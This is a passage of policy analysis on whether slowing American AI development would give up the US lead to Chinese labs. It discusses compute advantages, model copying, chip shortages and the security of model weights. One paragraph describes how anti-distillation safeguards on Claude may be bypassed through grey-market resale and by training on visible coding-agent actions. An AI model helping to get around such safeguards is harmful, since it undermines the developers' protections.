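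A strict policy could use up most of the United States' 16-fold compute advantage over the Chinese labs. Under the AI Futures Project's second option, companies could use 5% of their compute for capabilities research, and the project assumes that their safety research would contribute as much again to capabilities. Together, these are equivalent to using a tenth of American compute for capabilities research, which is still 1.6 times the Chinese labs' total compute. The United States could therefore stay slightly ahead in research compute even if China put every chip into research.

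The fact that Chinese labs progress partly by following American ones is also a limited argument for a complete halt. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs could still copy their existing models until they caught up. Losing a leader to follow would slow them mainly after that point. This favours the shorter estimate of about six months for catching up, unless American companies also cut off access to their models.

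Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are collecting answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers obtain 90% to 99% less data as a result, though it expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and points out that customers can still see the actions a coding agent takes. Chinese labs can train on these actions and check the resulting code by running it. The safeguards may therefore be weakest for software engineering, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

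### Do scarce chips make Chinese labs more inventive?

If a shortage of chips pushed Chinese labs to improve their software faster, they might not need American models for long. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to raise efficiency and lower costs through innovations in computing. *America First*, an essay that stresses how much Chinese labs depend on American models, also credits those labs with several techniques now central to the architecture of American models.

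Barnett's data support the idea that a lab can be inventive with few chips. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3, though he warns that his list probably overstates the Chinese share because developers tend to cite their own work. He thinks China and other rivals already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research, so American export controls are unlikely to slow it much.

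ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of chips gives China an advantage. Following Anson Ho of Epoch AI, it argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so should find improvements at least as fast. American labs probably also have more of the best researchers, and they can adopt Chinese methods as easily as Chinese labs adopt theirs. This is compatible with Barnett's results. The shortage may not stop Chinese labs from making discoveries, but there is little evidence that it helps them discover more than their American rivals.

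A single exceptional discovery could still close the gap. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a seven-month lead equals 4.3 times as much effective compute. A Chinese lab that found an efficiency gain of that size would catch up, but only for as long as it kept the method secret, and DeepSeek often publishes its methods. Gains this large are rare, and they often grow with the amount of compute used, which favours whoever has more chips.

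China's chip shortage may also be temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag in AI models for about ten years while catching up in chip production. On that schedule, the United States would lose little of its hardware advantage in a slowdown of about a year, but most of it in a unilateral slowdown of many years. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and distillation for the same reason, and argues that they could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would also profit from such controls.

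Security could matter as much as speed in keeping a US lead over China. AI Futures Project notes that US companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign government. If they raced ahead and China stole the result, the extra speed would add very little to their lead. Slowing down could leave them further ahead when the lead matters most, if it gave them time to secure their models. That benefit depends on whether companies use the time for security, and on how quickly security can improve against an attacker that is also improving.
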